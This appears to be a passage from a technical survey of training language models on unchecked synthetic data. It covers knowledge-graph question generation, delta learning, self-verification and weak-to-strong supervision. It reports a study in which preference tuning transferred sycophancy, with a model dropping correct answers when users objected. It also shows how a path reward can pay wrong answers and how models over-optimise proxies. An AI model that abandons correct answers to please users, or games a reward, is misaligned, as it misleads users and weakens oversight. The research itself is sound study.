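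Another published test question describes a man with pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, a disease in which tiny stones form in the lungs. The path leads from this disease to pulmonary hypertension, or high blood pressure in the lungs, and then to nitric oxide as a treatment. The question asks for the most appropriate therapy, but nitric oxide isn't among the options. The keyed answer is sildenafil, another drug that widens the blood vessels of the lungs.

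Sildenafil may well be the best of the four options, but the path contains no evidence for it. Gemini 2.0 Flash must have supplied that answer from its own knowledge, and the filtering did not remove it. For this question, the benchmark measures agreement with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the graph verifies only the background.

Even when every triple is true, a path may not be a valid argument. One training example goes from Au-Kline syndrome to drooping eyelids, which it may cause, then back to Turner syndrome, which may also cause them, and ends at an unusual angle of the elbow, a sign of Turner syndrome. A patient with Au-Kline syndrome has no particular reason to have the elbow sign. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning never mentions Au-Kline syndrome. It diagnoses Turner syndrome, finds that two of the options fit, and chooses between them by how common each sign is, which isn't in the path either.

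A few published examples can't show how common such items are. One result suggests they might matter on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, where an untrained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters scored 19.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Either this model shares misconceptions with QwQ-32B, which comes from the same developer, or some of the keyed answers are doubtful. A student trained on Gemini's other questions would have an advantage in predicting doubtful answers Gemini chose.

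### Rewarding agreement with the path

Kansal and Jha also used the paths as a reward for reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 19,660 questions with reasoning, then trained it by reinforcement learning on another 5,000. All the paths had one to three hops.

The reward has two parts. The model gets 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It also gets a reward for using the words of the path. Let $T(P)$ be the set of words in the names of the path's entities, and $T(r)$ the set of words in the model's reasoning. Then

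$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T(r) \cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|},$$

$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\big(1.2 \cdot \text{coverage} + 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,|T(r) \cap T(P)| \ge 2\,],\; 1.5\big).$$

The second term is a bonus for matching at least two words. A repetition penalty then reduces the result, to stop the model from earning the reward by repeating itself.

The mitotane path has five such words: adrenal, cortical, carcinoma, mitotane and hypercholesterolaemia (high cholesterol). Four of them are already in the question.

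| Response | Path reward | Answer reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all five words | 1.50 | 0.1 | 1.60 |
| Right answer, four words | 1.26 | 0.1 | 1.36 |
| Wrong answer, all five words | 1.50 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Right answer, no path words | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A wrong answer that mentions every entity gets a higher total reward than a right answer reached through different reasoning. The formula also checks only which words appear, so reasoning that denies any link between mitotane and cholesterol gets the full path reward. In practice, most responses will repeat terms from the question, so right answers should usually score higher than wrong ones.

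On ICD-Bench, the model scored 83.6%, compared with 76.0% for a version fine-tuned on all 24,660 questions without reinforcement learning. Its lead was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop questions, although neither version had trained on paths that long. With voting, the model also beat QwQ-Med-3, which is more than twice its size, by 59.1% to 49.7% on the hardest questions. On five-hop questions it scored 89.3%, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of late 2025.

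Kansal and Jha conclude that the model learned to compose facts. But 89.3% was the model's best score at any path length, which is odd if longer paths demand more reasoning. Dedhia and colleagues had also found that path length made no meaningful difference to how often the untrained QwQ-32B solved a question. One published five-hop path runs from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, through brain tumours, the drug hydroxycarbamide and pregnancy to the steroid oxandrolone. The model needed little more than the last link to correctly choose the option about birth defects from steroids, and it didn't mention brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide.

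Tests on an 8-billion-parameter version help to separate the two parts of the reward.

| Reward used after fine-tuning | ICD-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Answer only, with errors penalised | 79.5% |
| Path and answer, with errors penalised | 82.2% |
| Path and answer, with no penalty | 68.0% |

Rewarding answers alone produced most of the improvement, and adding the path reward contributed another 2.7 points, or about 98 questions. The path reward also worked by itself, perhaps because the path's words often include the answer. But without the penalty for errors, combining the two rewards did worse than no reinforcement learning, and without the fine-tuning stage, it did worse than rewarding answers alone.

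The fine-tuning stage adjusted only a small set of added weights, while the reinforcement learning stage updated the whole model. When the researchers limited reinforcement learning to the added weights too, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 66.8%. So the improvement over fine-tuning reflects both the new reward and the training of more of the model.

### Graphs extracted by a language model

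Most fields have no expert-made graph. A developer can have a language model extract one from documents. Such a graph can organise what the documents contain but, unlike an expert-made one, it can't provide an independent check on them.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes EntiGraph, which uses extraction to teach a model the contents of a small collection of texts. GPT-4 lists the important entities in a document, then writes about how pairs and triplets of them relate in it. Thirty entities make 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so GPT-4 can write thousands of different passages from even a short text.

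Yang applied this to 265 articles and short books, turning 1.3 million tokens (words or parts of words) into 455 million. Yang then trained Llama 3 8B on the result and tested it on multiple-choice questions about the texts, without providing the texts during the test.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, after EntiGraph training | 56.2% |
| GPT-4, without the texts | 51.3% |
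| GPT-4, with the texts | 86.1% |

The student beat its teacher only when the teacher had to answer without the texts it had used to write the training data. As with the medical paths, the extra information came from the material the teacher was given when it wrote the data.

The knowledge graph added variety to the training text. Training Llama 3 8B directly on the original texts made it worse, and training it on reworded copies helped much less than EntiGraph did. A model that learns "A is B" often fails when a question starts from B, and rewording the sentence may not fix this. Writing about many combinations of entities can present the same fact starting from different entities.

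But EntiGraph has no step that rejects false statements. If an article is wrong, the synthetic text can repeat the error in hundreds of contexts, and GPT-4 can add errors when it describes a relation. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) warn that when language models extract graphs, they often invent relations or reverse the direction of relations, and produce facts that nobody can trace to a source. Their alternative, GraphMERT, trains a small model on a trusted starter graph and links each new triple to the sentence that supports it. A reader can then check where a triple came from, although the sentence may be wrong.

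#### Looking for what the student doesn't know

The medical pipeline spread its questions evenly over the graph, so many covered facts that QwQ-32B had already learned. GraphGen, a 2025 system that also extracts its graph with a language model, tests the student first. It presents each fact as a true statement and as a negated one, measures the student's confidence in its judgments, and concentrates new questions on the facts where that confidence is most misplaced.

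Targeting the student's apparent gaps makes better use of a limited budget, but it can also concentrate the graph's errors, because a student that correctly rejects a false triple appears to have a gap in its knowledge. Suppose that 5% of the triples are false and the student rejects them all, while it knows 80% of the true ones. The apparent gaps then include the true triples it doesn't know, which make up 19% of the graph, and the false triples, which make up 5%. About a fifth of the targeted triples would be false, roughly four times the share in the whole graph.

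### Writing text to teach extraction

*InvertiTune* (Faez, Tahaei and colleagues, 2025) creates training data for extracting graphs from text by reversing the task. A language model has difficulty turning a long text into a graph, but it can describe a given graph in words fairly easily. The system takes a connected group of triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and has a language model write a passage about them. The passage is then used as the training input, with the triples as the target output.

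Wikidata contains many triples that would make poor training examples, such as identification numbers and web links, so the pipeline removes these with simple rules as it explores the graph. It also stops at entities whose further links would add only trivial facts. Faez and colleagues made 12,000 examples and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them. The model extracted graphs better than much larger models without this training.

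An outdated fact does less damage here than in medical training data. If Wikidata gives the wrong birthplace for a painter and the passage repeats it, the triple is still the right answer, because the task is to extract what the passage states. The training example is wrong only when the passage and the graph differ, for instance because the language model left out a triple or added a fact.

### Missing, outdated and context-dependent facts

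For questions about the world, the graph has to be right. The simulated experts described earlier wrote from copies of an invented graph that was complete and correct by definition, but no real graph is. Omissions are hard to handle because a statement can be true even if its triple is missing. Most entities in the medical graph have very few links. When Gemini writes three wrong options for a question, the path can support the right one, but it usually contains nothing that rules out the others. A missing triple can also lower the path reward for valid reasoning that departs from the stored path.

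Graphs maintained by hand are also expensive to build and soon become outdated, as Faez and colleagues note. A model trained on an old graph may recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned, and graders that check the answer against the same graph will mark it correct. Repeated training against a fixed graph would pull the student towards the graph's mistakes, as happens with any biased check.

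The hardest problem with medical knowledge graphs is that a triple rarely includes the conditions under which it holds. One training question comes from a single triple, that the drug aripiprazole may treat schizophrenia. The task is to choose the most appropriate long-term treatment for a particular patient from four antipsychotic drugs: aripiprazole, haloperidol, clozapine and risperidone. The choice depends on side effects and on why the patient stopped taking an earlier medicine. The triple contains none of this information, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had to supply it.

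Belova and colleagues suggest attaching qualifiers to triples, such as when a fact holds and how certain it is. They give the example of a drug whose effectiveness depends on what else the patient is taking. Adding qualifiers would require new methods for extracting and verifying them.

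## Can data that nothing has checked still improve a model?

Answer keys, proof checkers and knowledge graphs all add outside information to the training data. Some methods use none of these. Instead, a developer trains the student on responses from models no better than it is, without removing the wrong ones.

Training a student to prefer the better of two responses from weaker models can improve it, even though training it to copy such responses usually makes it worse. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took a public dataset of response pairs labeled by which response was better, and removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Supervised fine-tuning on the better response in each remaining pair lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Preference tuning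 the same starting model on the same pairs raised its score from 63.9 to 64.5.

### Learning from a difference

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and let $y_c$ and $y_r$ be the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. The delta learning hypothesis is that there are natural pairs, with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$, for which two things are true:

1. The chosen response is no better than what the student can already write, so copying it does not help.
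2. Preference tuning on the pair still raises the student above $\mu(x,y_c)$.

Most of the experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the student $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen copy of itself from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each pair, training increases

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

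where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. The value goes up whenever the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It does not depend on how good the chosen response is.

Geng and colleagues tested the hypothesis by defining quality as something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in several ways and counted the headings in its responses to new prompts.

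| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Copy responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Copy responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Copy responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one 3-heading response over another | 6.1 |

Training a model to copy responses with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, while training it to prefer three headings over two increased the number almost fourteenfold. Reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, and pairs with no difference in headings had almost no effect, so the difference within each pair must have caused the change.

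The student ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. The pairs pushed it toward more headings but contained no information about where to stop. This is a problem for any property that has a right amount, such as length, but not for a property such as accuracy, where more is always better.

### Matching a recipe with stronger teachers

Geng and colleagues then tried the method on Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for turning a Llama model into an assistant. Its preference data covers 271,000 prompts, with responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o ranked those responses at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter student but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller model of the same family, so the labels depended only on model size. The scores are averages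 over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The pair that matched the original recipe had a chosen teacher about as good as the student, but far better on the MATH benchmark (63.1 against 31.2), so the student's rise to 42.6 there may partly come from ordinary learning from better solutions. The Qwen 1.5B pair is clearer evidence because both teachers were weaker than the student on GSM8K. The chosen teacher scored 66.2 and the rejected teacher 39.2, yet the student improved from 76.0 to 79.8.

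Nobody checked the individual pairs, but the labels contained some outside information, namely the developer's knowledge that larger models are usually better. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels, and relabelling the pairs with its judgments did not improve the student's average.

The researchers also tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The student improved more as the quality difference grew, up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. The chosen teacher's quality mattered if it was well below the student's, but raising it above the student's level added little. Two pairings made the student worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and another strong model, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, wrote the rejected ones. During this training, the student became less likely to write either response. Geng and colleagues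 suspect that it was learning to avoid responses better than its own.

### Why two misleading teachers can point the right way

The paper proves that delta learning works in a simple case. Each model is a vector, and it labels a point by which side of a dividing plane the point is on. The true labels come from a vector $\theta^\star$. A model's accuracy depends only on its angle from $\theta^\star$, so a model 36° away is 80% accurate and one at 90° is no better than chance. If a student learns to prefer the labels of teacher $\theta_c$ over those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$, training moves it on average in the direction

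$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^\star$. The part of $v$ that points towards the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one, however bad both are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. Training improves the student at first if

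$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0,$$

where $e_0$ is the error part of the student (scaled to length one) and $e_v$ is the error part of $v$. The second term does harm only if $v$ pushes the student further into errors it already makes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this term is usually small. For an 80% accurate student and random teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

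The improvement can still be tiny. Suppose the student's errors are unrelated to the teachers', and the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other. With the same three accuracies, the formula for $v$ implies that the student will peak at 80.2% and then fall towards 57% if training continues. If both teachers err in the same direction, subtracting one from the other removes most of the error, and the student peaks at about 87% and settles at 85%. This may be a reason to take both teachers from one model family, even though shared errors make voting less accurate.

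### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model family, used the method for half of its main preference data and pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 for the other half. It reports that the two kinds of pair improved different skills and worked best together. In the pairs labelled by size, the chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B is much larger than the 7-billion-parameter student, so the result is evidence that labelling by size is convenient, but not that weak data is enough.

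Preference tuning can also pass on any other consistent difference between the teachers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) reports that when a user objects to a correct answer, Qwen3-32B abandons it 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B does. Training on the Olmo 3 size-labelled pairs raised the student's rate from about 12% to 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%, although the data contained no examples of this behaviour.

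Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much a superficial feature reveals about the label. If the chosen teacher uses the feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected teacher in a share $p_r$, then someone who sees only that feature can guess the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert.$$

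If one model uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 80% of the time. The student can then satisfy the training objective by writing more bullet points. More data from the same two models would not help, because these percentages would stay the same.

Delta learning did much worse in Curci and colleagues' experiments than in those of Geng and colleagues. On average, OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.80 points when trained on responses from many models that a judge had ranked, but lost 0.14 points when trained on data from single pairs of models. Geng and colleagues had found the two kinds of data equally good for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The studies used different students and mostly different teacher pairs, so it is unclear which difference matters. Curci and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance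 for most students by drawing responses from more models, still without a judge.

### A weak teacher's change as a direction

A model before and after reinforcement learning also forms a pair, and the difference between the two versions should reflect what the training rewarded. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, apply this difference to a stronger student. If $\pi_T$ is the small teacher after reinforcement learning, $\pi_{T_{\text{ref}}}$ the same teacher before it, and $\pi_S$ the original student, their method aims for

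$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_S(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T_{\text{ref}}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how far the student may move. Suppose a problem has one good approach and one bad one. Reinforcement learning raises the small teacher's chance of picking the good approach from 20% to 40%, and the student already picks it 70% of the time. Copying the teacher would pull the student down towards 40%. Applying the teacher's change, with $\alpha = 1$, moves the student up to 86%.

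The experiments showed the same contrast. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. A 7-billion-parameter student that began at 56.7% fell to roughly 50% when it imitated this teacher and rose to 63.1% when it learned from the teacher's change. The student's answers were not graded during training, but the teacher's had been, and the student received that information through the teacher's change. According to *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026), much of the signal is redundant. Using only the 10% of positions where the teacher had changed most gave better results than using all of them in seven of eight settings and equal results in the other.

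On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), which Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, keeps a check on the student as well. Let $g$ be the update that ordinary reinforcement learning would make to the student's scores for possible next tokens, and let $d$ be the direction, with length one, in which reinforcement learning changed the weak teacher's scores. OPRD replaces $g$ with

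$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d.$$

For example, if $g = (3, 4)$, $d = (1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, then $\tilde g = (4.5, 4)$. If the teacher had changed in the opposite direction, $d = (-1, 0)$, the result would be the same because the two minus signs cancel. The teacher therefore determines which part of the update to speed up, and the check determines which way the student moves, so a weak teacher does not limit the student. When the teacher and the check conflict, OPRD phases in the extra speed gradually.

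Park and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 38.7% on four mathematics benchmarks. The student averaged 51.9% with OPRD, while reinforcement learning alone and imitating the teacher each averaged 39.4%. These scores are averaged over five points during training, so they partly reflect how fast the student learned. On three tasks, Feng and colleagues' method averaged 37.8%, below reinforcement learning alone at 45.4% and OPRD at 60.8%. This suggests that the check on the student still contributes a lot.

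OPRD can also amplify an irrelevant change. On one set of puzzles, reinforcement learning had made the teacher's responses much shorter. The student quickly learned to be brief too, and stalled at 52.5%. When the researchers instead measured the teacher's change from a later version of the teacher, one saved after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5%.

A teacher's change seems more useful when it comes from training than when it comes from size alone. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several pairs on a Qwen3-8B student that averaged 18.4% on eight mathematics benchmarks.

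| Difference applied to the student | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after and before reinforcement learning | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after and before supervised fine-tuning | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, neither with extra training | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, neither with extra training | 17.4% |

This casts some doubt on delta learning's use of size as a label, although Wu and colleagues used token probabilities instead of preference pairs. In their experiments, differences between Qwen3 models helped Qwen3 students but did almost nothing for the older Qwen2.5 models, or made them slightly worse.

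### Judging an answer and producing it

A model that trains on its own answers might also be able to check them. This can work if the model judges answers better than it produces them, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. Similarly, many people who cannot name the capital of Australia can recognise it in a list.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measure the gap for facts. A model's score for producing answers is simply its chance of giving the right one. For judging, let $t$ be the share of right answers it accepts, $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $\alpha$ now the share of candidate answers that are wrong. Its score is

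$$(1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha\,(1-f) - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha).$$

The last term subtracts what a model could score by always accepting or always rejecting. If half the candidates are wrong, a model that accepts everything scores zero.

To control what the models had seen, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and wrote ten sentences about each. They trained eight models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on these sentences and tested them during training. Every model learned to judge the facts before it could produce them. The gap between the two abilities usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the gap reopened, because the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts much faster than the ability to judge them.

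The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers tested on old share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The models could neither produce nor judge the least documented facts. They could judge but not produce facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for the best documented ones. A self-check is therefore most useful for facts in the middle group.

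A model is unreliable at filtering its own data for facts that have changed. When the researchers replaced an invented fact's answer with a new one and continued training, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers. Such a model would keep the outdated answer when filtering its own data.

### Training on answers the model has approved

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) turned self-checking into a training method. They gave Qwen3-4B about 88,000 mathematics, science and programming questions without answers. The model wrote up to eight solutions to each question and then judged each one in three stages: whether it fitted the question, whether its facts were right, and whether it was correct overall. Each stage used up to five separate judgments, and a solution entered the training data only if every judgment from all three stages was favourable.

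With eight solutions per question and five judgments per stage, the trained model gained 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and 6.7 on HMMT, another mathematics competition. The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points in mathematics is the sum of these two, so its gains of 11.1 points in science and 8.3 in programming, each covering two tests, are probably sums as well. An 8-billion-parameter model also improved, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model's gains were smaller and less consistent. The method did use some known answers, because the researchers used scores on other benchmarks to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

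Stricter judging helped only when the model wrote enough solutions for each question. When it wrote few, repeated judging rejected so many of them that little training data remained.

In programming, training the model on its own unfiltered solutions made it worse. This seems to contradict the result of Zhang, Bai and colleagues, whose similar model improved after training on unchecked programs. Both studies used roughly 10,000 programming questions but differed in the model version, the sampling settings and the number of solutions per question, so whether unchecked self-training helps apparently depends on such details. Filtering may make self-training more dependable.

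### Mistakes that a self-judge confirms

A model is likely to approve its own mistake if the belief that produced the mistake also guides its judgment. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) tested a related weakness by having Qwen3-14B read 20 passages about real discoveries made after its training and 19 plausible but false ones. The model wrote a series of questions and answers about each passage and checked whether they were consistent with what it already knew. Fourteen of the true passages and 13 of the false ones passed every check. A judge that accepts true and false passages equally often adds no information about which are true. The study is small, though, and Choi designed the false passages to be convincing, so a model's own errors may be easier or harder to detect.

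Asking the same judge repeatedly helps only if its mistakes vary. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones on a single judgment. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are correct when each answer must pass several judgments. In the middle column, the judgments are independent. In the last column, the judge always accepts a tenth of the wrong answers and accepts each of the others half the time.

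| Judgments an answer must pass | Correct, if mistakes are independent | Correct, if a tenth of wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 66% |
| 15 | over 99% | 47% |

Lee and Liang's strictest setting requires fifteen judgments. With that many, the judge in the last column rejects most of the right answers by chance but still accepts every wrong answer that always fools it, so a stricter filter can produce worse data. Tan and colleagues found errors that a model repeated in all fifteen of its samples, and errors of this kind are the most likely to cause the problem. Lee and Liang's gains suggest that such errors did not dominate their data, perhaps because their three stages used different questions.

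### Text sampled without a prompt

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) used neither questions nor a check on the data. They gave base models, which have not been trained as assistants, only the marker that begins a text and let them write whatever came next. They then trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 5 million tokens of this text at a very low learning rate.

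After training on text it had generated, the model improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Some gains lasted, but on GSM8K, training on text sampled at a high temperature caused an early jump that faded towards the original score. Training on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection did not produce these gains, so they did not come from further training alone.

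The researchers next kept this student fixed and changed the model that wrote the text. The student's own text helped most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same generation. Qwen3-8B was more capable than either, but its text helped less. Text from Llama-3.2-1B helped least and often did harm. A Llama student gained no more from Qwen text than from its own, so the usefulness of the text depended on the pairing of source and student rather than on the source alone.

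Similarity to the test questions doesn't explain the gain, because samples unlike anything in GSM8K raised the GSM8K score as much as more similar ones did. High probability under the student model doesn't explain it either. At high temperature, the student assigned almost equal probability to its own text and Llama's, but only its own text improved its reasoning.

Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the source and student must be compatible. They suggest that text from a related model changes the student in ways that fit what it has already learned, but they did not measure this directly. No one can yet measure compatibility before training, so the term mostly describes which pairings worked.

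### Was the ability already there?

Text that a model samples from itself contains no new information about the world, so any improvement must come from something already in the model. Alemohammad and colleagues call this latent capability resurfacing. Consistent with this, they found that the same training on its own text gave Llama-3.2-1B small gains in multiple-choice comprehension, no gains in mathematics, and worse results in programming. They also cite an earlier finding that even random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model but not Llama or OLMo models. In their view, a model's original training determines which abilities can resurface.

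They also found that the gains do not come from rehearsing memorised text. In Pythia, another model family, self-training cut word-for-word reproduction of the original training text by more than 95% while benchmark scores held steady or improved.

"Latent ability" can mean that a model already produces the right answer, but in a form that the scoring program rejects. It can also mean that the model already solves a problem occasionally and, after training, solves it more often. The dispute over pass@$k$ concerns this second meaning. Greater reliability probably accounts for much of the gain that Zhang, Bai and colleagues found.

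The same explanation may apply to delta learning. The student that reached 79.8 on GSM8K had learned from teachers that scored 66.2 and 39.2, so it could not have reached that level by copying either one. It more likely learned from the pairs which of its own ways of answering to use more often. If so, a student with no good way of answering would gain little from the pairs.

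## How far can a strong model surpass a weaker supervisor?

People are weak supervisors of AI systems more capable than they are. If such a system writes a million lines of complicated code, a person cannot reliably judge whether the code is safe to run, so some of the labels they provide for further training will be wrong. Researchers study this problem by training a large language model on labels from a much smaller one. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can measure how much of the larger model's ability the poor labels bring out.

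Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this experiment and its usual score, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score after training on ground truth} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and a strong student trained on its labels answers 72%. The same strong model would answer 80% if trained on ground truth. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied every label, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0.

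### Training GPT-4 on a small model's labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a series of models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model to reproduce those labels.

The experiments used 22 language datasets converted into two-way choices, such as whether an answer to a science question is right. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling, where it had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred.

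| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Intermediate teachers |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the responses |

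Students beat their teachers in almost every combination. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later repeated the language experiments and found a positive PGR on all but four datasets. But results were worst in reward modelling, the closest of the three tasks to how developers use human supervision. A developer normally trains a reward model on human preferences and then trains an assistant to score well on it. Burns and colleagues did not explain why results differed between tasks, and concluded that training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods.

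Their most successful remedy lets the student disagree with its teacher. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the student gives to "true", $f_w(x)$ the teacher's probability, and $\hat f(x)$ the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Training then minimises

$$\text{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard loss that is smallest when $f(x)$ equals the target on the right. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the student gives 90% to "true" and the teacher gives 40%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 40%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.85$, so the student nearly keeps its original judgment.

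With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to GPT-3.5. The method also reinforces the student's confident mistakes, so it needs a student whose confident judgments are mostly right. It also sets the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the examples count as true, which relies on knowing that the datasets are balanced.

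In chess, the researchers bridged a large gap between supervisor and student in steps, with a small model teaching a slightly larger one, which then taught a larger one still. This helped the largest students most, but it made little difference on language tasks and none in reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the models to predict the text of the responses, without preference labels. This raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

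#### Choosing which labels to trust

When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the peak would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

A supervisor could instead drop the labels most likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels in which the teacher was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to recognise questions that the strong model can already answer. They use the strong model's own answers to those questions and the teacher's labels for the rest. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the teacher's internal activations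 to estimate whether each label is correct. The student trains on the trusted labels and can then teach a larger model.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that combining a strong model's initial beliefs with weak labels does not generally lead to the truth, because both are biased. For example, if the true value is 12, the model's initial estimate is 8 and the weak label is 11, every weighted average of the two is below 12. If the weak label is 14, some weighted average equals 12, but nobody can choose the right weights without knowing the answer.

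### Methods found by Claude agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was the much newer Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

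The comparison with people is loose because the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also needed some guidance, so each began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study published in April, reports that without these directions the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human result.

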